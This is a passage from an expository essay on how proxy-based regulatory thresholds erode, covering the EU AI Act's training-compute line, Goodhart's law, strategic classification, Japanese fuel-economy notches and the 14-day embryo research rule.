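# Regulatory thresholds that rest on proxies: how they erode, and how to design them for AI

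## Bright lines, proxies and what they stand for

Regulators often cannot measure the danger that worries them, so they set a legal limit on something related that they can measure. Drinking laws use age as a proxy for maturity, and traffic laws use speed as a proxy for careful driving. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

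The threshold of 10^25 operations is a proxy for risk, since the one operation that takes a model past it presumably doesn't make the model dangerous. The legislators' reasoning, which appears on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, has two steps. First, systemic risks, roughly harms large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole, come from unusually high capabilities. Second, the amount of computation used in training was one reasonable approximation for capabilities when the law took effect. Either step can fail without the other, because a model can use a great deal of computation and still be good at very little, or be very capable and pose little risk.

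The *target*, T, is what the rule-maker cares about, such as the ability to cause serious harm. The *proxy*, M, is the measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of the target. The *threshold*, c, is the value of M above which obligations begin or conduct becomes unlawful. The rule treats any case where M > c as though it had T. Lawyers call a threshold a *bright line* when it is so precise that applying it takes almost no judgement.

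### What the AI measures count

Several quantities could serve as M for an AI model, and they measure quite different things.

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust them, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For many language models, a good estimate is six times the product of the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU line.

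Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token from a huge body of text. Developers then train it further, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. Rule-writers and researchers don't always count the same stages. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, uses "training compute" to mean only the final pretraining run, while the EU total also includes later training and generating artificial training data.

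A model also uses compute when it answers, a process engineers call *inference*. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model's answers can together use several orders of magnitude more. Letting a model work longer on a hard question often improves the answer, and a count of training compute doesn't reflect that improvement.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark is only useful for comparing models within some range of ability, because very weak models all fail it and very strong ones all get nearly everything right.

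A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. They acknowledge that one number doesn't fully capture ability. Some Anthropic models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that mixes text with images.

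### Why write down a number at all?

The EU could have told developers of dangerous models only to take proper care. Lawyers would call that instruction a *standard*, and a numerical limit a *rule*. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) illustrated the difference with a police officer, who can enforce a limit of 55 miles per hour just by finding out how fast a car was going, but who has to decide what safe driving is if the instructions are to "ensure safe driving".

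Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards mostly by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts or officials give a standard its content afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write, because somebody must settle the details in advance, but a standard takes more work to use, both for the person wondering what the law permits and for the official who judges the conduct later. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

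A rule is written once, while a standard must be interpreted in every case, so rules should be most useful where there are many cases. Few models reach the EU threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, and that training one large enough to reach the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. A regulator could perhaps have judged so few models one by one. But the threshold also lets the much larger number of developers below it learn, with almost no effort, that the heavier duties don't apply to them. The Commission gives a similar reason for a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps developers tell whether they have a general-purpose model: many of them must answer that question, so the test should be easy to run.

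A threshold on training compute can also be applied before a model is trained. Developers allocate chips before a large training run begins, so they can know in advance that they will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, and the law requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. At that stage, they can try to forecast the model's abilities but cannot test them.

A numerical threshold also treats developers equally, since two with the same M get the same answer whatever their size, nationality or skill at lobbying. Schauer thought that writers on law often overstate the case for rules based on certainty and predictability. He put more weight on power, and the publisher's summary of *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) describes rules as devices for allocating it among decision-makers. A numerical threshold shifts discretion from the official who applies the law to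 whoever chose the number. This is attractive if one expects the official to be weak, biased or under pressure, but much less so if the official will know things in five years that the drafters could not have known.

A precise threshold can still depend on imprecise measurements. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25.

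### Two ways of being wrong

Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people have *entrenched*, meaning that they follow it even when breaking it would better serve its purpose. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs because they tend to annoy diners. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog, and *under-inclusive* because it doesn't cover bears or pigs. Most rules have both faults. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book, gives the example of a drinking age of 21, which allows older people who cannot handle alcohol to drink. It presumably also stops some sensible 20-year-olds from drinking.

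On this account, even a well-drafted rule produces such errors. If the restaurant's doorman lets in every dog that seems calm, he has stopped applying "no dogs" and started applying "no nuisances", which is a standard and has all the drawbacks of one. Schauer treats the difference between rules and standards as a matter of degree, and real laws fall at many points between the two. The EU threshold is one of the softer ones, because a developer whose model exceeds it may argue that the model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission may designate a model that is below the threshold.

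Drafters can also reduce the errors by making the rule more complicated. Kaplow insists that this choice is separate from the choice between rules and standards, since a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. Compute alone would put a chess program or a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP over the Commission's lower line, so officials added a second condition that the model must be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. This excludes the chess program and the weather model, but it still covers a model that only transcribes speech. For such cases the Commission falls back on judgement and says that a model with only narrow abilities is not general-purpose, even if it meets both conditions.

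The table below sorts 200 imaginary models, 20 of which could cause serious harm. All the numbers are invented.

| | Has the target property T | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Over the line (M > c)** | 16 caught | 12 false alarms (over-inclusion) |
| **At or under the line (M ≤ c)** | 4 misses (under-inclusion) | 168 left alone |

Two figures summarize how well this line identifies dangerous models. Of the 28 models over it, 16 are dangerous, so P(T | M > c) is about 57%. Of the 20 dangerous models, 4 are not over it, so P(M ≤ c | T) is 20%. *Erosion* is the weakening over time of the link between exceeding the threshold and having the target property. It can show up in either figure, even while the number in the law stays the same.

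*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper that favours using compute lines as a first filter, accepts that both kinds of error occur, since some models with high training compute may be of little concern and some with low compute could be risky. It is harder to say how many there are of each. To fill in the table, a regulator would need to know T for every model, and would then not need a proxy. At most, it can examine some models closely on both sides of the line and estimate the rest.

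Even that assumes some agreement on what the target property, T, is. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is an uncertain legal category that mostly stands in for how little anyone knows about these models. The Act's own definition partly supports this. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a level that will change over time. A model could therefore lose the target property because its competitors improved, even though it could still do as much harm as before.

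### Forbid, oblige, or look closer

Suppose the regulator in the invented example lowers the line, and now misses only 1 dangerous model but raises 45 false alarms. That is 3 fewer misses and 33 more false alarms, or 11 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. Lowering the line is worthwhile only if a miss is more than eleven times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it is depends a good deal on what happens to a model that crosses the line, and thresholds are used for at least three different purposes.

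Some thresholds *forbid* an activity. The 14-day rule in embryo research, for instance, bars scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond two weeks. A false alarm here forfeits all the value of the forbidden activity. For AI, that could mean losing a harmless and useful model, so the eleven-to-one test is hard to pass unless the ban would prevent extreme harm. Sometimes the harm is that extreme, or people reasonably fear that it is.

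Other thresholds, including the EU's, *oblige*, meaning that the activity may go ahead but with duties attached. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties, which include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and security for both the model and its hardware. A false alarm makes the developer pay for this work needlessly. A company that has just spent tens of millions of euros on training can probably afford it, but the expense would weigh more on a small firm if training became cheap. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect the duties up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

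The mildest thresholds only trigger a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute this way, as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. A false alarm then takes some staff time and perhaps causes a short delay, so a regulator can accept a great many of them to avoid one miss, and the threshold should be low. But a closer look doesn't prevent anything by itself. If reviewers cannot recognise a dangerous model, or have no power to act when they find one, flagging it achieves very little, and the case for a low threshold is weaker than this comparison suggests.

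The jobs a threshold can do also differ in how much the regulator learns about its own mistakes. A threshold that triggers testing or closer scrutiny produces evidence about the models above it, including harmless ones that didn't need to be covered. A ban mostly prevents that evidence, because if no one may train a model above the threshold, no one finds out how many of those models would have been safe.

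## Five ways a proxy stops tracking its target

The invented table of 200 models describes a single moment. Some years later, the same threshold may sort models much less well. This can happen in at least five ways: drift, arrival, lost resolution, bunching and substitution. The first three can happen without anyone avoiding the rule. Bunching is a response to the rule, and substitution can be deliberate or accidental.

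### Erosion that nobody intends

*Drift* means that the same amount of M comes to yield a different amount of T. Suppose a government taxes large engines because it wants fewer powerful cars on the road. Engineers learn to get more power out of each litre, and after twenty years a car well under the tax line may be more powerful than any the legislators had in mind. The engineers wanted better engines and may never have thought about the tax. Training compute drifts in the same way, because developers learn to get a given ability from fewer operations. The same M can also come to yield less T. A tax on houses worth over a million dollars, meant for mansions, reaches ordinary houses once prices have risen enough.

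Drift can worsen one of the two figures from the invented example while improving the other. Suppose better methods make 10 of the 168 harmless models under the line dangerous, along with 6 of the 12 harmless models over it. The regulator now misses 14 of 36 dangerous models, or 39%, up from 20%. But 22 of the 28 models over the line are now dangerous, or 79%, up from 57%. A regulator who examined only models over the line would conclude that the line had become more accurate. Detecting drift requires testing cases with the same M in different years, including cases well below c, to check whether T is rising.

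*Arrival* happens when rule-makers set a threshold that nobody can yet reach, and someone eventually reaches it. An old common-law maxim gave landowners the air above their land with no upper limit. This caused little trouble until there were aircraft. Then a single flight was arguably a trespass against every landowner beneath it, and courts had to decide how much of the sky a landowner needed.

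Until a first case exceeds c, the share of cases over c that have T is zero divided by zero, so the drafters could only forecast it. If the forecast turns out to be right, the threshold works as intended and nothing has eroded. But people probably agree more easily to a limit that doesn't yet restrict them, so wide support in the early years isn't much evidence that they would accept it once it does. Arrival is visible as a long period with no cases near the threshold, followed by a first one.

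*Lost resolution* means that the measure can no longer distinguish cases on one side of the line from cases on the other. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design range. Suppose a bridge authority closes its bridge at 150 km/h, but the gauge hardly ever shows more than 140. The bridge would then stay open in a hurricane. This can become a problem even if the gauge doesn't get worse, because as storms get stronger, readings from very different storms crowd together near the top of the scale. Resolution can also disappear when cases become so similar on M that measurement error is larger than the differences between them. Two measurements of the same case may then fall on opposite sides of the line.

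### Bunching, and the evidence from cars

*Bunching* is a build-up of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. For example, chip makers have designed products to fit just under export limits. Economists have studied bunching mostly at *notches*, points where a tiny change in behaviour causes a jump in what someone owes. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is a notch because a developer just over it takes on a whole set of duties.

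Some of the best field evidence comes from *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012), which studied two American policies: the Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars with poor fuel economy, and the fuel economy labels that new cars must carry. Both policies treat cars differently on either side of certain ratings. Manufacturers fine-tuned the ratings so that their cars just qualified for the better treatment.

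Japan's fuel economy standards provide a cleaner test, because the government moved the thresholds partway through. Manufacturers must meet a minimum average fuel economy across the cars they sell, and the requirement falls in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of two schedules, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. A manufacturer could therefore make compliance easier by adding weight, even though a heavier car burns more fuel.

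Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government data on all new vehicle models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted these into 10 kg weight bins and estimated how many there would have been in each bin without the steps. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the steps. They then raised the curve between the steps until it accounted for the same total number of vehicles, since the extra vehicles at each step must have come from other weights. They assumed that every extra vehicle came from the weight class immediately below, which, if anything, understates how much weight manufacturers added.

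At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many vehicles as the curve predicted. Manufacturers had made these vehicles about 115 kg heavier on average. Across the steps of the older schedule, the ratio of actual to predicted vehicles ranged from 2.1 to 8.5, with the highest at 2,020 kg. Overall, the policy made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with more steps, at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. That rules out most explanations unrelated to the regulations. If buyers had liked cars of 1,520 kg, for instance, a new schedule would have given them no reason to change their minds.

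These percentages count versions of a vehicle, not vehicles sold, so a rare model counts as much as a popular one. The comparison is with a flat fuel standard of similar strictness, not with having no standard. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra weight at around $1 billion a year, a rough estimate based on the deaths that heavier cars cause. But in their simulations, a weight-based standard still did better than a flat one if manufacturers couldn't trade compliance, because it spread the burden more evenly. The added weight cancelled only part of that gain. So a threshold can cause a good deal of bunching and still be better than the available alternative.

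Firms also don't always bunch when they have a reason to. Ito and Sallee mention evidence that livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit in federal regulation. They contrast this with the US Clean Air Act, which exempts sufficiently small firms. Becker and Henderson found no evidence that firms changed their size to escape the Act, though firms did locate in counties where its restrictions didn't apply.

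### Substitution

Setting up in an unregulated county is an example of *substitution*, in which people reach T by a route that M doesn't count. The factory still pollutes, but the restrictions don't apply there. The firm may have chosen the county for its cheap land rather than to avoid the rules. Similarly, adding an electric motor to a small petrol engine makes a car more powerful without increasing a tax based on engine size, whether or not the manufacturer meant to avoid the tax. In AI, an example is letting a model compute for longer while it answers.

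Substitution shows up as cases that have T despite a low M, often far below the threshold. This resembles drift, but in drift the old route to T becomes more productive, whereas substitution uses a different route. A regulator can offset drift by lowering c. But lowering c on an engine-size tax would do very little about electric motors, and a fully electric car would escape the tax at any value of c.

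### Gaming or improvement?

Suppose the developers of 6 of the 16 dangerous models over the line in the invented example cut their training compute to just under it. If the smaller models are just as dangerous, the regulator now misses 10 of 20 dangerous models. If the cut has made them harmless, the regulator misses 4 of 14, so the miss rate rises from 20% to 29% even though there are six fewer dangerous models. A chart of training compute would show the same cluster under the line in both cases. Neither the cluster nor the miss rate is enough to tell whether the threshold worked.

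Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*, which concerns how people change their behaviour once they know the rule that will classify them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses causality to distinguish *improvement*, which changes the target for the better, from *gaming*, which changes the classification but not the target. In the paper's example, a company favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more have improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but they are gaming the rule if good engineers merely happen to contribute more.

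When a threshold limits danger, improvement means reducing T. Training compute is at least partly a cause of ability, so a developer who uses less of it and changes nothing else will usually get a weaker model, which counts as improvement here. A developer who makes up for the lost compute with better data may have gamed the threshold or just done good engineering, but the effect on T is the same either way. Many real responses will combine improvement and gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, a 2026 paper on linear classifiers, models gaming and improvement as occurring together, with the rule itself affecting where gaming happens.

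Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give some support for the view that regulators should only use measures that cause T. They consider a lender that judges borrowers by something that affects repayment, such as income, and ignores things that are merely correlated with repayment. They prove that a sufficiently demanding rule of this kind can end up making no mistakes, because borrowers who fall short will raise their incomes until they can repay. The proof assumes that every doubtful borrower can improve enough and has enough to gain from doing so, and the experiments use synthetic data. Real borrowers, and real AI developers, may be unable to improve enough or may find it too expensive.

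Miller and colleagues also show that a measure can encourage improvement without being a cause of the target, if changing the cause is the easiest way to move the measure. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) illustrates this with a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. In a simplified version, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, while an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. But matching one hour of studying on both scores would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. A teacher who weights the test and the homework suitably can therefore make studying the best use of the student's time, even though it is the slower way to raise either score alone.

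Improvement also becomes more attractive if it lasts. In the model of *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), a person never chooses to improve if

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻,

where c⁺ is the cost of a unit of improvement and c⁻ the cost of a unit of gaming. Between them, β and γ, both less than 1, capture how much the person cares about the future and how much of an improvement persists. If both are 0.9, the left side is 0.19c⁺, so improvement can cost about five times as much as gaming before it becomes hopeless. Beyond that point no arrangement of thresholds will bring it about.

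Distance from the threshold also affects whether people game it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a choice between manipulation and improvement, in which improvement takes more effort but tends to move people further. People just short of the threshold don't have far to go, so they manipulate, even when others further away choose to improve. If developers behave like this, a tight cluster at a threshold is a reason to suspect gaming, though it isn't proof. There is little doubt in the Japanese case, because the weight manufacturers added made their cars less efficient, which was the opposite of what the fuel standard was for.

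### How this relates to Goodhart's law

People often group all of these problems under Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell had noticed the problem independently, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim 2020). Most people know a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In that version, "target" means a number that people try to hit, which is M, not T.

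Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four variants, using a proxy M, a goal G and a threshold c. In the *regressional* variant, M equals G plus random noise. Cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and noise that pushed M up, so G is lower than M would suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which would select some tall people who don't play well.

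This error exists from the day a rule takes effect. Any threshold on an imperfect proxy includes some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should catch, so this isn't one of the five kinds of erosion. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the taxonomy, suggests for much the same reason that it isn't what Goodhart's law is about. The error can still be worse than people expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise does only mild damage. But if extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of G, then among the cases with the highest M, a higher M goes with a lower G. A correlation that a regulator checked in the middle of the range might therefore not hold at a threshold set far out in the tail.

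In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Lost resolution often belongs here, and Manheim and Garrabrant use the wind gauge as an example of this variant. Arrival is close to it, since the first case over the line is outside anything the drafters observed. In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action changes the relationship, as when someone uses a model of wind speeds to site so many windmills that they slow the wind. Drift is sometimes causal, because a tax on engine size gives engineers another reason to get more power from small engines. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people pursuing their own goals, and it covers bunching and deliberate substitution.

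The two lists don't match neatly because they classify different things. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the link between proxy and goal to collapse, and they sort the effects by how that happens. The five kinds of erosion describe what happens to cases around a fixed line, whatever the cause. Drift and arrival can happen without anyone optimising M, or even knowing about the rule, and they are then not Goodhart effects on the strict definition. Treating all erosion as Goodhart's law seems a mistake, because it encourages regulators to look for cheats, and catching every cheat would not address the erosion caused by ordinary improvements in engines.

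### Telling them apart in data

A regulator who finds a dangerous model below the threshold knows that the threshold missed it, but not why. To help find the reason, the regulator can count the cases at each value of M and test T directly on a sample of cases from both sides of the threshold.

| | Counts of cases by M | Direct tests of T |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Nothing unusual at c | T rises over time among cases with the same M |
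| Arrival | No cases near c for years, then a first one | No results from above c until then |
| Lost resolution | Readings crowd together, or repeat measurements fall on both sides of c | T differs widely among cases that M can't separate |
| Bunching | A cluster on the favourable side of c, which moves if c moves | The clustered cases have as much T as before if they gamed, and less if they improved |
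| Substitution | Nothing unusual at c | T appears at low M, in cases that share something M leaves out |

Drift and substitution are the hardest to separate, because both produce dangerous cases well below the line without changing the number of cases near it. A regulator can tell them apart by comparing cases that took the same route. If petrol cars with the same engine size and no electric motor are getting more powerful, that is drift. If only the cars with electric motors are, it is substitution. The regulator therefore needs to know how each case came about as well as its value of M, so a rule that only requires people to report M is not enough.

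Bunching is easier to recognise, given enough cases. Ito and Sallee had nearly 18,000 records over thirteen years, and the schedule changed partway through. Far fewer AI models are near a regulatory threshold, and three just below it could easily be a coincidence. A regulator would probably learn more from the developers' planning documents, which might show why a training run stopped where it did.

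## The 14-day rule in embryo research

In 1984 a British committee recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and more than a dozen countries have since made this limit law. For about thirty years nobody could grow an embryo long enough to break it. Then researchers learned to keep embryos alive almost to the limit, which is a case of arrival. They also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which is closer to substitution because a count of days means little for such structures. Changing the number of days might deal with the first problem but would do almost nothing about the second.

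### Why 14 days?

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, and governments had to decide whether scientists could study the leftover embryos. In the United States, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare's Ethics Advisory Board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021). Its 1979 report cautiously supported research, provided that nobody kept an embryo alive for longer than 14 days. The Board linked this limit to when an embryo finishes implanting in the womb. At the time, 14 days seemed more than enough, according to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*

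Britain set up its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Some members thought research on embryos was always wrong, while most would accept it under fairly strict conditions. A ban might have held back IVF, but unlimited research would have outraged people who believe life deserves full protection from fertilisation, so the committee looked for a cut-off. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, credits the choice of day 14 to Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee.

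McLaren's reason was the *primitive streak*, a structure that appears at about that time and is the first visible sign of a body plan. The embryo's cells then begin to separate into the three layers that form different tissues. At around the same time, the embryo loses the ability to split into twins. On one view, an embryo that could still become two people isn't yet a particular individual, so destroying it doesn't destroy anyone.

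Other dates were available, and each had something to be said for it:

| Days after fertilisation | What happens at about this time |
|---|---|
| 5 | Implantation begins, if the embryo is in a womb |
| 11 | Implantation ends |
| 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear, and twinning ceases to be possible |
| 17 | Early neural development begins |
| 22–23 | The central nervous system begins to form |

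The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists thought a limit of 17 days might be appropriate. The committee also noted that a utilitarian, concerned mainly with whether the embryo could suffer, might set the limit a few days before the nervous system begins to form, to be safe. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law, reviews these options in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017). He adds that there has never been a consensus on why the primitive streak matters morally. Legislators didn't need one, because they could vote for the same limit for different and even incompatible reasons.

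The rule therefore used a clear proxy for an unclear target. In the invented example of 200 AI models, a regulator could test some models for danger and estimate how often the threshold misclassified them. There is no test for whether an embryo has moral status, and people who disagree about that would fill in the table differently even if they agreed on every biological fact.

Warnock preferred a number of days to a stage of development because it would be easier to enforce. In an essay written long afterwards, Warnock (2017) imagines a scientist accused of keeping an embryo for too long, who argues that it was developing unusually slowly. Each case would need its own expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14", she writes, and an inspector can check the records.

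The resulting law uses both the primitive streak and a day count. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the streak has appeared. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest, not counting time in storage. An embryo that develops quickly therefore reaches its limit before day 14, while a slow one gets no extra time. This seems a sensible way to combine a proxy that is close to the target with one that is easy to measure, and it rules out the defence that Warnock was worried about.

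At first the rule barely restricted researchers. According to Warnock, nobody before 2016 had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and most had lasted three to five. As Matthews and colleagues point out, supporters of research gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the limit, while people who opposed all embryo research gave up the complete ban they wanted. The rule became a compromise for both sides only once researchers could keep embryos alive long enough to reach the limit.

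The limit also helped keep the parliamentary debate manageable. Some members raised fears about experiments on beings that could feel. Montgomery notes that ministers could point to the strict limit and reply that the vote did not concern such experiments.

### Reaching day 13

In 2016, teams at Rockefeller University in New York (Deglincerti and colleagues) and at Cambridge (Shahbazi and colleagues) reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. The embryos continued to organise themselves without any tissue from a mother. According to *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021), the embryos also contained a kind of yolk sac tissue that scientists couldn't have predicted from mice.

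Both teams stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. British law required the Cambridge team to do so. The United States withholds federal money from embryo research but doesn't forbid private work past 14 days, so the Rockefeller team had no legal duty to stop. It did so out of respect for the international norm. Matthews and colleagues found that scientists generally appeared to respect the limit whether or not their country had made it law.

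Other researchers have grown monkey embryos for up to 21 days, which suggests that human embryos could also survive past day 14. British laboratories now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, and no longer because they lack the technology to grow them further, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethics in biology and medicine. The Warnock committee had expected researchers to approach the limit much sooner. Its members never thought that reaching day 13 would take more than 30 years, Warnock said at a conference reported in Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock report and the 14-day rule*.

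The case for a longer limit rests mainly on what scientists could learn. They can study embryos in the laboratory until day 14 and examine embryos from miscarried pregnancies from about day 28, which leaves a gap in their knowledge between the two. Many pregnancies fail during this gap, and disorders such as heart malformations and neural tube defects originate in early development. Clark and colleagues estimate that studying how such diseases begin would require growing embryos to around days 26 to 30. Nearly all of the embryos would be left over from IVF, and clinics would otherwise destroy them.

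Several bodies have therefore recommended a 28-day limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands is one, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research, is another. In November 2024 it found evidence of support for a longer limit, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. An international group of experts has since proposed a "roadmap" to a 28-day limit, according to Progress Educational Trust's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*.

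The 14-day limit is based on a feature of the embryo, while the argument for a 28-day limit is that researchers can get their information elsewhere from that point. Day 28 also falls after the central nervous system begins to form, on days 22 to 23. Anyone who accepted the old limit because it came safely before any nervous system would need a new reason to accept this one.

Concern about suffering gives a fairly good reason for a 28-day limit. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that put the earliest basic sensitivity to touch at around eight weeks. Its estimates for possible pain perception range from 12–18 weeks to 22–24 weeks. But this reason doesn't apply if the concern is individuality, because an embryo is as unable to become twins on day 15 as on day 28.

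In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited activities, without setting a new limit. Its guidelines aren't law, but many laboratories follow them. Under the new guidelines, a specialist committee could consider each proposal where national law allows the research and the public broadly supports it. The committee would ask whether the scientific aim justified the extra time and whether the project used as few embryos as possible. Most of the working group wanted a longer limit and some dissented, but all agreed to drop the prohibition.

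### Should the limit move?

Opponents of extension argue that a new technique doesn't change what an embryo is. If day 14 was the right limit in 1984, being able to culture embryos for longer doesn't obviously make it wrong now. BMJ's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021) returns to the Warnock committee's reasoning, including the point about twins, and calls the rule "a clever fudge" between incompatible views.

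Supporters can reply that the rule always balanced respect for embryos against the value of knowledge, and that the value of the knowledge has grown. In 1984 researchers would have learned nothing from an extra two weeks, but now the extra time might help them explain miscarriages. This reply works only if day 14 was the result of such a balance. On Montgomery's reading of the law, the HFEA weighs the benefits of each project up to day 14, but after that the research is banned, however important the results might be. If so, better science is a reason for Parliament to reconsider the limit, but it doesn't determine whether the limit should change.

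Trust is the other main concern. To critics, removing the limit just as it begins to constrain research looks like a slippery slope. Warnock shared some of this worry, although she supported embryo research. She believed that even two or three extra days would teach scientists a surprising amount, but she still wanted to keep the rule for the time being, for reasons she admitted were political. Opponents of the 1990 Act had predicted that scientists would come to ignore any limit. An early extension would let those opponents say they had been right, and could endanger everything gained since.

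The British limit is still in force ten years after the first embryos reached day 13, which is some evidence against the prediction that the rule would collapse as soon as it began to constrain research. It doesn't show that a second limit would be as firm. If Parliament moved the limit to day 28 because the extra days would allow useful research, scientists could make the same argument for going past day 28, although the supply of miscarried embryos would weaken it.

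Warnock also thought that researchers should make full use of the second week before asking for a third. Clark and colleagues list the same argument, and add that scientists ought to show the public what the first seven days had taught them and how it had helped patients. This argument for waiting should weaken as laboratories do the work. Cavaliere makes a more lasting objection, that showing research is feasible and beneficial doesn't answer people who think it wrong, and that a compromise is valuable partly because it respects their view. But others in the same society think it wrong to give up knowledge that could prevent miscarriages, and respect for different views doesn't determine how often a compromise should be renegotiated.

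The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule since early 2025. It published two background papers that November and then held a Citizens' Summit with more than 100 people from across the UK. The Council's *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* gave mid-2026 as the date for a final report, but by June the Council had moved the date to the autumn. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. It may not end the argument, because the Council intends to set out the options and their implications without advocating any.

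### Models that skip the count

Meanwhile, a growing amount of research involves no embryo in the usual sense. *Stem cell-based embryo models* are made without fertilisation, from human stem cells that can organise themselves under the right conditions into something like part or all of an early embryo. Researchers can make these models in large numbers, alter them more easily than embryos, and often learn from them without destroying an embryo.

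Early models reproduced only particular features. A 2014 model was a flat pattern of cells, and a 2020 model, called a gastruloid, imitated how an embryo develops a front and a back end. In 2021 three groups reported human *blastoids*, which resemble the blastocyst, the stage shortly before implantation. One group made them by reprogramming fibroblasts, which are ordinary connective tissue cells. By 2023 researchers had used stem cells to model a human embryo at two weeks, the age at which the law stops work on real ones. More recent human models include trunk-like structures, in which the precursors of the spinal cord and vertebrae develop together. Mouse models have gone further, and in 2022 they reached the stage at which organs begin to form.

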